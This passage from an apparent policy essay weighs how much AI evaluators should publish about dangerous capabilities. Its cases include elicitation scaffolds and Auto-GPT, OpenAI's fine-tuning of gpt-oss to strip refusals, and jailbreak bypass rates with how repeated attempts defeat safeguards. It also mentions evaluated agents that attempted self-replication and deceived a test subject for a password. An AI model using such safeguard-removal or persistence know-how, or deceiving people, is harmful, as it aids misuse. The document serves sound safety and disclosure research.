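This also makes a list of weaknesses less useful to an attacker, who may hire a specialist to make up for a weakness that the next model does not have. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 no longer had many of the weaknesses that the designers of AI attack systems had worked around. As a result, the success rates of five existing systems on the short web challenges rose from between 27 and 39 percent with GPT-4o to between 40 and 49 percent with GPT-5. Bottlenecks outside the model, such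 as materials and manual skill, change more slowly, so information about them stays useful for longer.

### "Can" and "cannot"

A single success proves that a model can do something under the conditions of the test, but no number of failures proves that it cannot. If a model fails ten out of ten attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The model might also do better with a different scaffold or a more skilled user.

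In its brief on who should see what information, the Frontier Model Forum notes that some experts want more openness about every category of information when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argue that the details should be less hazardous because evaluators have already checked that the ability is absent, and that outsiders need the details to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum says that researchers may choose to publish only high-level information, such as the overall level of risk.

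Rapid progress strengthens the case for outside checking. If a report says only that a model cannot do a task, readers can't judge how long that claim will hold. They also need to know how close the model came and how hard the evaluators tried. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months by its February 2026 estimate, down from 8 months by its November 2025 estimate. Two later models substantially exceeded both trends. Suppose a harmful project requires an eight-hour task and a model can complete only one-hour tasks, which leaves it three doublings short. The claim that the model cannot do the task would hold for two years at the slower rate and about 14 months at the faster one. If the model could already complete four-hour tasks, the claim would hold for less than five months at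 the faster rate.

The idea that the details are harmless is harder to defend, because a developer cannot recall a published report, even if it later updates the claims. If evaluators describe a threat, the tasks and the model's near misses because the model failed, their description will still be public when a later model succeeds. Readers would then only have to try the new model on the same tasks. That model could be open-weight, so its developer could not refuse them access. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 and the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time of testing, trailed the leading closed models by only 4 to 7 months.

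A report on what models fail to do may also show what they can do. The February report found that no model could complete an attack, but it also named two that could complete the opening stages. Readers of such a report learn which parts of the work they can already hand to a model, and the models' failure to finish the attack does not make that information safe.

The experts' proposal therefore works better for some details than for others. Developers can usually give the model version, the date, the number of attempts, the amount of effort and an overall measure of how close the model came to succeeding. These details help outsiders judge the claim. Before developers publish which hazardous step stopped the model and why, they should ask whether they would still be comfortable with that information being public after a model gets past the step. The broad finding that cyber agents are bad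 at planning easily meets this standard, but an expert's account of exactly where a model's laboratory advice went wrong, and what the right advice would have been, probably would not.

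## Publishing how a capability was drawn out of a model

A model's first answer often understates what it can do, so evaluators put much of their work into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Other people can reuse the resulting method, unlike a score, which only describes one model on one test. A good method may also work on the next model, on an open-weight model without safeguards, or on a harmful task the evaluators never tried.

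The method used to draw out a capability can matter as much as the model. In 2023 the research group ARC Evals, now METR, gave AI agents 12 tasks to carry out on a computer. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 completed two of the tasks with a simple scaffold and four with a fuller one, which added a web browser and let the model pass subtasks to fresh copies of itself. An earlier version of GPT-4 with nearly the same fuller scaffold completed only one. These figures are rough, because each agent tried each task once and the researchers had developed the browser partly on one of the tasks. Still, anyone who had the fuller scaffold could have attached it to a later model.

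### Four levels of description

Evaluators can describe a method in more or less detail. The table runs from the safest level to the most reusable.

| Level | What an honest reader can judge | What an attacker can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Effort spent, such as hours, money and staff skill | Whether the evaluators tried hard | Almost nothing beyond a rough price |
| Class of technique, such as tools, planning aids or further training | Whether they tried the obvious things | A direction in which to search |
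| Full recipe, with exact prompts, data and settings | Whether they did it well | The method, if he has the skill and money to carry it out |
| Working code or a trained model | Whether the result holds when someone else runs the test | The ability itself, with little skill |

The second level is sometimes only slightly safer than the third. For example, an attacker might have 20 approaches to improving a model at some task, in four classes of five, and only one of them works. If each takes 20 hours to try, trying them in random order takes 210 hours on average. Knowing the right class cuts that to 60 hours, the recipe cuts it to 20, and working code cuts it to perhaps one. Naming the class therefore saves the attacker 150 hours, while the recipe saves another 40 and the code about 19 more.

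Naming the class of technique that worked saves readers no effort if it is the one everybody tries first. Reporting that an agent did better with a web browser, for example, reveals little. An evaluator who finds that an unfamiliar class works has more reason to withhold it, and has to be careful about reporting failures too. If there were only four candidates, listing the three that failed would identify the one that worked.

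Counting hours also understates the danger of publishing code. The calculation assumes an attacker who could carry out any of the 20 approaches, but someone who cannot program might finish in an afternoon with the code and would never finish with only the recipe. Code can also turn up in unexpected places. A security company came across New York University's ransomware prototype and mistook it for the work of criminals.

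### Auto-GPT and the GPT-4 system card

The best-documented case of someone picking up an elicitation method from an evaluation report comes from ARC Evals' early work. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the group tested whether the model could survive and spread on its own by earning money, using it to get more computing power, installing copies of itself on new machines and changing its plans when they failed. OpenAI described the tests in GPT-4's system card.

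By 30 March the programmer Toran Bruce Richards had published Auto-GPT, a free program that lets GPT-4 pursue a goal over many steps. In a written exchange, Richards told ARC Evals that the description in the system card had inspired him. ARC Evals had not released the code of its agents, so he had to write his own, but knowing the class of technique was enough for a capable programmer to do so. The idea takes only a sentence to explain. In the talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes, the leader of ARC Evals, described writing a small amount of code that turns a language model into something more like an agent.

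ARC Evals published its own report that August on four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. Of the agents' 48 attempts at tasks, nine succeeded and three partly succeeded. All four agents found a password in a set of files, but none completed any of the eight hardest tasks. One agent, told to trick a consenting student into giving up a password, researched the wrong person and built an unconvincing web page. Kinniment and colleagues, who wrote the report, concluded that the agents were far from being able to spread on their own, but that a better scaffold, further training or a larger model might change this.

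The group cut much of the report before publishing it, including the full transcripts of the agents' runs and more detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. It offered to consider requests from safety researchers for more access, and planned to share some of the material with AI companies and policymakers.

ARC Evals staff did not think the cuts were needed. Opinions varied, but their best guess was that a fuller report would reduce risk overall and do little to advance dangerous capabilities. They also guessed that most stakeholders would approve of publishing one. This mattered to them because of the unilateralist's curse, the danger that the most optimistic member of a group acts for everyone. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns. Without a consensus or much public discussion, ARC Evals chose caution for the time being.

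Most of the caution ended after about five months, when the January 2024 version of the paper printed the agents' starting prompts and linked to full transcripts. The code stayed private. Releasing material in stages seems reasonable when a method's risk is unclear, because a group can publish more later but cannot take back what it has published.

### Would the same tools have appeared anyway?

ARC Evals thought that a project like Auto-GPT would probably have emerged soon anyway, partly because LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models, had appeared independently before ARC Evals published its work. This is decent evidence that other programmers already had the general idea, but weaker evidence about timing, since a toolkit for developers is not a finished program that anyone can give a goal to. If the system card brought Auto-GPT forward by a month, the resulting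 harm is whatever extra misuse took place because people had the program a month early, which nobody has measured. Auto-GPT was a legitimate project, so the episode shows that a skilled reader used a published description, but not that an attacker did.

*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (Christiano, 2023) gives more examples of independent discovery. For example, within two months of GPT-3's release, several people separately found that the model did better when it wrote out its reasoning. Christiano was not a neutral judge, because he had encouraged ARC Evals' work and co-authored its paper. He wrote the essay at the group's request. He favoured publishing test results, discussions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in agent design when they are hard to separate from the results. He estimated that the benefits of sharing information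 about capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI, but called this a wild guess.

That ratio does not apply to misuse. Christiano was mainly weighing the risk that AI systems escape human control, and the downside he considered was faster progress by AI companies. He also argued that people who build models already know what the models can do, so published information mostly helps outsiders, such as policymakers. Most criminals are also outsiders, so this argument counts against publishing when the concern is crime.

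### Weak models and weak tests

The main argument for describing the method is that readers otherwise cannot tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because the test failed to reveal it. Suppose experts think there is a 50 percent chance that a model can do some dangerous task, and the model then fails the test. If the method would reveal a real ability nine times out of ten, the chance that the model has it falls to about 9 percent. If a careless method would reveal it only three times out of ten, the chance is still about 41 percent. A company might release the model in the first case and hold it back in the second, but readers could not tell which case applied from a report that gave only the score.

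Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) make this argument most strongly in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They complain that developers routinely withhold what others would need to check a safety claim, so the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible. They want NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to require more disclosure.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief on biological tests recommends sharing the details of "model enhancements", its term for scaffolds, further training and similar methods, only within trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers. According to a footnote, many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted the details made public, but there was too little consensus for this. The Forum suggests a compromise close to the first two levels in the table. Evaluators might publish an estimate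 of their effort, such as the hours they spent, and high-level principles, such as having given the model tools.

Opinion may be moving towards openness about elicitation methods. The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguished testing for dangerous capabilities from drawing out more dangerous ones, and cautioned that methods for drawing them out could be sensitive to share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) omits this caution from the matching passage and recommends that evaluation reports document the elicitation procedure, along with the system version, the task and the criteria for success. It does not explain the change or say how detailed the documentation should be, so an evaluator could follow both editions by naming the type of technique and withholding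 the detailed steps.

### A study of fraud and cybercrime

The UK institute AISI had to decide how much of its method to publish when it tested whether AI models help with romance scams, the impersonation of company executives, and identity theft. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 models. In each scenario, the researchers sent a fixed series of 12 requests that followed a crime from planning to expansion. Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 6 on how ready the material was to use and, separately, on how much it added to a web search.

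The models mostly gave little help. On the first scale, 88.5 percent of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning they were refusals or generic. On the second, 67.5 percent were no more helpful than a basic search.

Mai and colleagues also compared several classes of approach a criminal might take to get help, and published how well each worked. One class raised the average score by 0.86 points for readiness and 1.20 points for information, compared with openly criminal requests. Another made no measurable difference. They named the classes but withheld the requests, the detailed grading rules and the code, which verified researchers can ask for.

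An attacker could use this comparison to decide what to try first. It probably helps him little, because earlier research and companies' reports of real misuse had already described the class of approach that worked, and even that approach seldom produced anything ready to use. Readiness depended more on the choice of model than on the choice of approach. Among models whose safety training other people had already removed, 22.5 percent of answers scored 4 or more for readiness, compared with 5.6 percent overall. These models were freely available before the study, but the figures confirm that they are useful to criminals.

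Honest readers need to know how hard the evaluators tried. Mai and colleagues tested only low-effort approaches that an ordinary criminal might attempt, and they warn that more sophisticated ones would probably get more help. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could achieve. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the public summary from the AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions that the study covered only text but not that the approaches were low-effort. Someone who read only the summary could easily mistake a light test for a thorough one. AISI could have prevented this by adding one sentence about effort, which would not have helped attackers.

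The abstract by Mai and colleagues on AISI's website refers to a standard web search baseline, but nobody in the study did the tasks with a search engine. Experts instead judged what a search would have found, which the full paper lists as a limitation. The share of answers that beat a web search is therefore an informed estimate, and the study did not measure uplift the way a randomised trial would.

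### OpenAI's worst-case training study

OpenAI faced a harder decision in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further, so testing the released version reveals little about what a determined attacker could make of it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by making the model as dangerous as they could. They trained one version to stop refusing harmful requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology and computer attacks.

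The assumed attacker had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The trained model rarely refused anything. In biology it still scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on three of four internal tests, and one point above it on the fourth. In cyber tests it never beat o3, and none of the models could complete the practice network attacks without hints. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" danger threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

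Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries can learn something from their paper about how to do such training. They published it because they gave only high-level details and thought the value of being open about the process outweighed the risk. They did not release the trained models.

In the table's terms, the paper reveals more than the class of technique but less than a full recipe. It describes the kind of training, the tools and the sources of data, and names several public datasets. This fits poorly with the brief from the Forum, of which OpenAI is a member, which recommends keeping the specific data used to improve a model's biology scores private even from trusted networks. The paper also lists methods that barely helped, which an attacker who reads it can skip. In the cyber tests, for instance, none of the extra methods that Wallace and colleagues tried added more than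 four percentage points.

But few people have the large budget and experience of training models needed to use such advice, and an attacker who did would almost certainly know the general approach already. Earlier researchers had shown many times that further training can remove a model's refusals, and altered versions of other open-weight models were easy to find. If OpenAI had released the trained model, attackers without that money or experience could have used it, and OpenAI could never have withdrawn it. Keeping the model private probably prevented more harm than any cut to the paper could have.

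The published details also help readers see where the test may have been weak, which they could not tell just from knowing that gpt-oss scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and fairly small training datasets. They did not give competing open-weight models the same extra training, so the comparison probably makes those models look weaker than they are.

METR, formerly ARC Evals, reviewed the method before the release under a nondisclosure agreement (METR, 2025). It saw more than the public did, with access to a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from a trial on another model. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR counted eight as carried out and one more as partly addressed.

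One of METR's recommendations shows what a reviewer can do with this kind of access. o3 had beaten the human experts on three of four biology tests, but not on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. That test therefore mattered most in deciding whether a model was dangerous, so METR asked OpenAI to train gpt-oss on data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI did so, and the model still fell short of the experts. Before the change, the model could have failed only because nobody had trained it for the task.

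Private review has drawbacks of its own. OpenAI limited METR's review to recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and it had the right to approve what METR published. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for "High" biological capability in advance, but it never told METR what they were. METR could therefore vouch for much of the method but not for the standard OpenAI used to judge the result.

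### General techniques and tuned recipes

Defenders of openness have a good argument about general techniques. Companies compete to build agents that browse, plan and use tools, and they publish or sell what works, so an evaluator who stays silent about planning aids withholds almost nothing. The OpenAI study supports this for cyber tasks. Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw on those tasks were general, such as wasting time or giving up too early, and special training in computer attacks barely helped. An attacker who wants a better hacking agent may therefore do best to wait for commercial agents to improve.

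The argument does not cover a recipe that evaluators have tuned to a harmful task. Christiano observes that general innovations usually matter less than the laborious work of adapting a model to a particular field. Companies do this work for programming or customer service because customers pay for it, but no honest company adapts a model to making biological weapons. Evaluators may be the only skilled people who do similar work on harmful tasks and publish their results. If they found a recipe that worked well, an attacker could not readily get it elsewhere, and the first premise of the argument for withholding would hold.

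It is less clear that such recipes add much. In the OpenAI study, most of the improvement in biology came from two general methods: removing the model's refusals and giving it a web browser. But this was one study of a 2025 model with limited training data, and a larger effort on a stronger model might produce different results. Legitimate work could also give attackers much of the same benefit without any evaluation report. METR notes that its review did not cover the possibility that a biology start-up retrains the model for its own purposes and releases the result.

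Evaluators have little reason to hide a familiar class of technique, and good reason to state how hard they tried to draw out the capability. They can show a tuned recipe to outside reviewers, as OpenAI partly did, and keep the trained model to themselves. An unfamiliar technique that works unusually well is harder to handle, because even its name could save an attacker most of the search. In that case evaluators may be able to publish only the hours, the budget and a reviewer's verdict, and the public would have to trust the reviewer's judgment that the test was strong.

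## Announcing that a model is dangerous

Evaluators can withhold every detail of their method and still publish the conclusion that a model is dangerous. That conclusion alone may draw attackers' attention to a kind of harm they had not considered, show them that an attempt could succeed, or point them to a particular model.

In the formula for added harm, (N × u × Δp + M × p) × L, attention raises M, the number of groups drawn in. Feasibility and choice mainly raise Δp, the gain for groups already planning an attack. These groups are less likely to give up once they know success is possible, and they get better help if they pick a better model. An evaluator who limits one of these effects may not limit the others. For example, OpenAI's August 2026 notice about Astra could hardly affect anyone's choice of model, since OpenAI had not yet released Astra, but readers could still conclude that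 critical cyber capabilities were probably achievable.

### Drawing people to a kind of harm

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, sent a message about chemical and biological weapons to Muhammad Atif, the head of the group's military committee. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them", through repeated Western warnings about how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy.

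Pita and Gunaratna think al-Zawahiri may have had in mind William Cohen, the US defence secretary at the time. In November 1997 Cohen had held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little of a biological agent could kill half the population of Washington. He did not explain how to carry out such an attack. If his warning did catch al-Zawahiri's attention, it was an attention hazard, even though Cohen meant to protect the public.

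But one message is weak evidence, and other facts in the same article count against al-Zawahiri's account. Al-Qaeda had set up a committee for weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and in 1998 Usama bin Ladin had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. Former CIA director George Tenet traced the group's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Al-Zawahiri may have been describing when he and Atif began to take biological weapons seriously, rather than when the group first heard of them.

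The programme also achieved very little. It began in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed, but the microbiologist who worked for him could not obtain the organism and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000, and his replacement had only a bachelor's degree. Al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory after the US-led invasion in October 2001. American warnings may therefore have added one group to M, but that group's p was close to zero.

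Drawing a group to a harder method can even reduce harm. Suppose a group has a 20 percent chance of killing 50 people by ordinary means, which is 10 expected deaths. If a warning persuades it to try something with a 0.01 percent chance of killing 10,000 people instead, the expected deaths fall to 1. But if an AI model has raised that chance to 0.5 percent, the expected deaths rise to 50. Cohen's warning gave viewers an idea but no means of carrying it out. A warning about AI differs in an important way, because people who read that a model is dangerous may be able to ask that model for help.

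### The novice study of 2026

Some evaluators acknowledge that their results could attract people who want to misuse AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with computer-based biology tasks. Most of the researchers came from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for them, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

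The study had 57 novice participants in two cohorts. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds, such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long coding task, with or without AI. There were eight task sets, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could compare answers from several of the leading models of mid-2025.

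Novices with AI did better than the controls on seven of the eight task sets. Zhang and colleagues report that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but also that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a ratio of only about 3.5. The larger number is probably a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), since they label its interval that way. Novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong, but the questions were very hard. On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had worked without it.

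The one task set on which AI did not help was a long virology exercise, where the control group scored 58 percent and the AI group 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this removed the need for a literature search, which AI would have helped with. If they are right, the correct document can sometimes help a novice as much as a model can. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable than the others.

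The finding about safeguards is weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, 89.6 percent of participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, Zhang and colleagues say only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. Not mentioning difficulty is different from reporting little of it, and some participants may never have triggered a safeguard. Many journalists and would-be attackers will read only the abstract and come away with the stronger claim.

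In the paper's closing impact statement, Zhang and colleagues describe their work as a potential "barrier-lowering" attention hazard. Lack of expertise has long kept most people away from dangerous biology, and the study indicates that a chatbot can provide some of that expertise. Someone who had ruled out biology as too difficult might reconsider after reading the study.

The paper gives three reasons for publishing anyway. First, it argues that hiding the evidence would obscure a rapidly changing risk and hold back regulation, training and controls on access. Second, biosecurity specialists need early evidence so that they can prepare before such abilities are widespread. Third, the paper contains only overall results and no operational detail.

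Omitting operational detail keeps Δp low but does little to reduce M, because the overall results would still attract people. The other reasons do address the hazard, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain why they could not have briefed governments and AI companies privately. They most likely published to put pressure on both. They conclude that governments and developers must either show that released models do not make dangerous biology much easier or put much stronger protections in place, and companies can more easily ignore a private briefing than a published paper.

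Stating the paper's limits in its abstract would have made it less attractive to attackers, with almost no downside. The novices did no laboratory work, and in the larger laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI did not measurably help novices finish the work. A would-be attacker who knew both facts would have much less reason for confidence than one who had read only that AI makes novices four times as accurate.

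### What a rival learns from "it can be done"

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI faced a purer form of the feasibility problem, because they wanted to announce a discovery without revealing anything about how they had made it. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps online messages and payments secure. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public, and that the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attack by future quantum computers, did not have these weaknesses.

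The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

The public heard the news from the US government on 2 December, in two rather different tones. The NSA, the US agency for codebreaking and communications security, and two other government offices said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies endorsed the faster move, and a cryptography researcher called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in *Tech Giants Unite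 Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

Investors reacted before the companies had explained anything. Bitcoin fell by more than 10 percent on 3 December, to below $51,000, its lowest price since August 2024, according to Tangermann's *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (2026). Besides the official warning, another possible cause was advice from the head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to assume that two common methods were affected, including one that Bitcoin uses to sign transactions (Euronews, *Bitcoin sinks to two-year low after NSA warning on AI and cryptography*, 2026).

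A rival company or a foreign intelligence agency could learn something from this without seeing any mathematics. Suppose it had put the chance that AI could find such a weakness at 20 percent. A year's search would cost $10 million, would succeed half the time if there was something to find, and would be worth $40 million if it succeeded. The expected value of the search was 0.2 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $4 million, so the organization would not have started the search. Once it knows the weakness exists, the expected value rises to $20 million, and it will probably start.

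The numbers are invented, but the statement contains other clues that would affect a real calculation. Two teams found weaknesses separately, so success probably did not depend on one team's luck. Both used models they had not yet released, which suggests how capable a rival's model may need to be. Exact dates might have shown how long the work took, and so roughly what it cost, which may be one reason for withholding them.

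Outsiders also tried to work out where the weakness was. On 2 December, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the methods that the NSA wanted operators to look for with those it still accepted, and concluded that one widely used family of algorithms was probably affected. Schneier (2026) reached the same conclusion in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, and later added that a reliable source had confirmed it. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less sure, because the NSA had recommended the same alternatives before anyone announced a discovery. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, inferred in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that AI had probably made no progress on the mathematical problem behind an older method, because the NSA still accepted that method.

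If these inferences are right, a rival knows that a search can succeed and where to begin. This is hard to avoid when defenders must act, because they want to know which systems to replace first. Officials can limit the problem if one remedy works for everything. They could have told everyone to move to the new standards without listing what to look for, but operators with thousands of systems would have known less about where to start.

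Anthropic had been more open a few days earlier, on 30 November, when it published research on a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new standards. Bellovin judged that the attack had little immediate practical relevance because it would require a quantum computer larger than the universe. Publishing a method that nobody can use lets other researchers check it and carries little risk. The later findings concerned cryptography that people rely on now, so withholding the method was reasonable even though the companies saw no immediate threat.

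Saying so little also caused problems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, the government agency responsible for civilian standards, named no algorithms, that academic experts mostly kept quiet, and that those who knew the facts were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. The public had to rely on fragments from people who may or may not have had inside information. He fears that panic will lead organisations to replace their encryption hastily, which would be expensive and could take down important systems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the joint statement of 5 December as an attempt to avoid a repeat of the previous days' confusion.

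### How much sooner rivals catch up

The harm from showing that something is feasible depends on how soon rivals would have found out for themselves. Adler (2025), in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, calls the announcement of a powerful model a leading indicator that similar models will soon follow. Adler, who used to lead dangerous capability testing at OpenAI, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model about four months after OpenAI previewed it.

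This example does not show that OpenAI's announcement helped DeepSeek, which may have been doing similar work already. Adler himself thinks that AI companies have few secrets left and mostly improve their models with more data and computing power. If so, rivals would soon catch up anyway, and the only harm from an announcement would be what they do with the time it saves them. Schneier noted reports that OpenAI had told its researchers to stop working on breaking cryptography, and he similarly expected this to help for only a few months, until open-source models caught up.

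Defenders can use the same months to replace affected systems. If, without a warning, a rival would find a weakness in three years and defenders would replace the affected systems in five, the rival would have a two-year gap in which to exploit it. If a warning brings the rival's discovery forward by one year and the replacement forward by three, both happen after two years and the gap disappears. If the warning speeds up the replacement by only six months, the gap grows to two and a half years. A warning therefore shortens the gap only if it speeds up defenders more than attackers.

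Anthropic and OpenAI said they now plan to replace the cryptography in their own systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and to finish critical systems sooner. Many organisations will take longer. Attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, so each month of delay adds messages that no later replacement can protect. Bellovin notes that this matters greatly to the NSA, which has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, and much less to someone whose shopping history might leak in 75 years. On balance, the case for announcing this discovery without the method looks strong, because defenders could not have replaced cryptography across the internet in secret.

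### Pointing to a model

Someone planning an attack can learn which model to use from a public comparison, but not from a general warning that AI can help with attacks. In early 2025, DeepSeek released a rival to o1 that anyone could download. Anthropic's leaders called it the most concerning model the company had ever tested. According to Adler, they said it had few if any protections against helping with sensitive biological tasks, though it was not yet highly capable at them.

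A model's usefulness to an attacker depends on both its ability and its protection. Suppose model A can answer 60 percent of an attacker's questions, but its safeguards let through only 5 percent of them, so he gets useful help 3 percent of the time. Model B can answer only 20 percent, but its safeguards let through 90 percent, so he gets useful help 18 percent of the time. If he relied on an ordinary ranking by ability, he would choose A, which is worse for his purposes. He would choose B if he also learned how weak its safeguards were.

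The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators not to single out especially vulnerable models. The calculation supports this advice, because an ordinary ranking doesn't identify the least protected model. The advice also guards against a conflict of interest. Many evaluators work for AI companies and gain when people think a competitor's model is unsafe, as Adler acknowledges in Anthropic's case.

Evaluators lose little by following the advice when the developer can still fix the model. They can tell the developer privately, then name the model publicly once it is fixed or a deadline passes. This is called coordinated disclosure. In the meantime, they can report the range of results across all the models they tested. They should be careful about publishing a full table of named models, because any reader can find the weakest one in it, even if the text doesn't name that model.

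Open-weight models are harder to deal with, because the developer cannot fix them after release and naming a poorly protected one could help attackers for years. But the name could also help companies that host the model decide to add their own filters, customers choose a different model, and governments press the developer to do better next time. A sensible compromise is to name the model when these groups can act on the warning, but to leave out the harmful tasks it helps with most.

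A published comparison of models has little immediate effect on which one attackers choose if they cannot use the model it describes as dangerous. Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview while giving access only to selected organisations, so most attackers could not have chosen it. They could still learn from the announcement what to expect from later models.

### Objections to keeping quiet

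Many people have already heard that AI might help with weapons. In June 2025, for example, *Fortune* reported that OpenAI expected some of its coming models to reach its "High" danger threshold for biology, and that Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*). If 90 percent of potential attackers already know the general idea, another announcement can inform at most the other 10 percent. The attention effect of a typical system card is therefore probably small now.

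Later announcements can still do harm after press coverage, because they may contain a different kind of news. OpenAI's 2025 warning was a forecast, while a later test result can confirm that a model has the ability. Journalists also don't always pass on an evaluator's caution. Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training, which is easy to shorten to a claim that it can. An attacker who sees only the headline will react to the shorter version, so evaluators have reason to state the uncertainty in the first sentence of a summary.

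A second common reply is that users can compare models themselves. Anyone can put the same question to several chatbots in a few minutes and see which refuse, but novices are much less able to judge the answers than skilled biologists or programmers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with AI who said they were 100 percent confident were right only about 45 percent of the time, and about half of all participants with AI expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A published ranking by experts would therefore give a novice something he could not easily work out alone, although he might still lack the skill to use the better answers.

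Silence also leaves defenders unwarned. They often outnumber attackers and are harder to reach privately. A developer can quietly tell a few government agencies about a dangerous model, but not every hospital, bank and software company. Anthropic and OpenAI also noted in their joint statement that American companies are not the only ones doing such research. If a less careful group makes the same discovery first, it may tell nobody, and defenders will learn of the danger only when someone exploits the discovery.

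## Publishing how often safeguards are bypassed

Evaluators who test a model's safeguards can publish four kinds of findings: the bypass rate, the time a skilled tester needed to find a way through, the general class of weakness that let the attempts work, and the exact method the tester used. An attacker can use only the method directly, but the other three may help him decide where to look and whether looking is worth his time. Readers can easily confuse these findings with weaker evidence, such as the novice study's 89.6 percent, which is a percentage of people, not attempts.

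### What a rate means for someone who keeps trying

A low bypass rate can sound safer than it is. If each attempt has a chance p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 4 percent per attempt, 50 attempts succeed at least once 87 percent of the time.

Published rates for leading models are in this range. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, lists 54 models by the chance that a single attempt breaks their safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. For chemical misuse, the rate was 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. By the formula, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 attempts on the first model and 49 on the second. This fourfold difference matters to a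 company choosing between the two models, but it may delay a patient attacker by only an hour or two.

But attempts are rarely independent. A 4 percent rate could mean that one request in 25 always gets through and the other 24 never do. Someone who picked one of these requests at random and repeated it 50 times would then have a 4 percent chance of success, not 87 percent. An attacker who adjusts his approach after each refusal might do much better.

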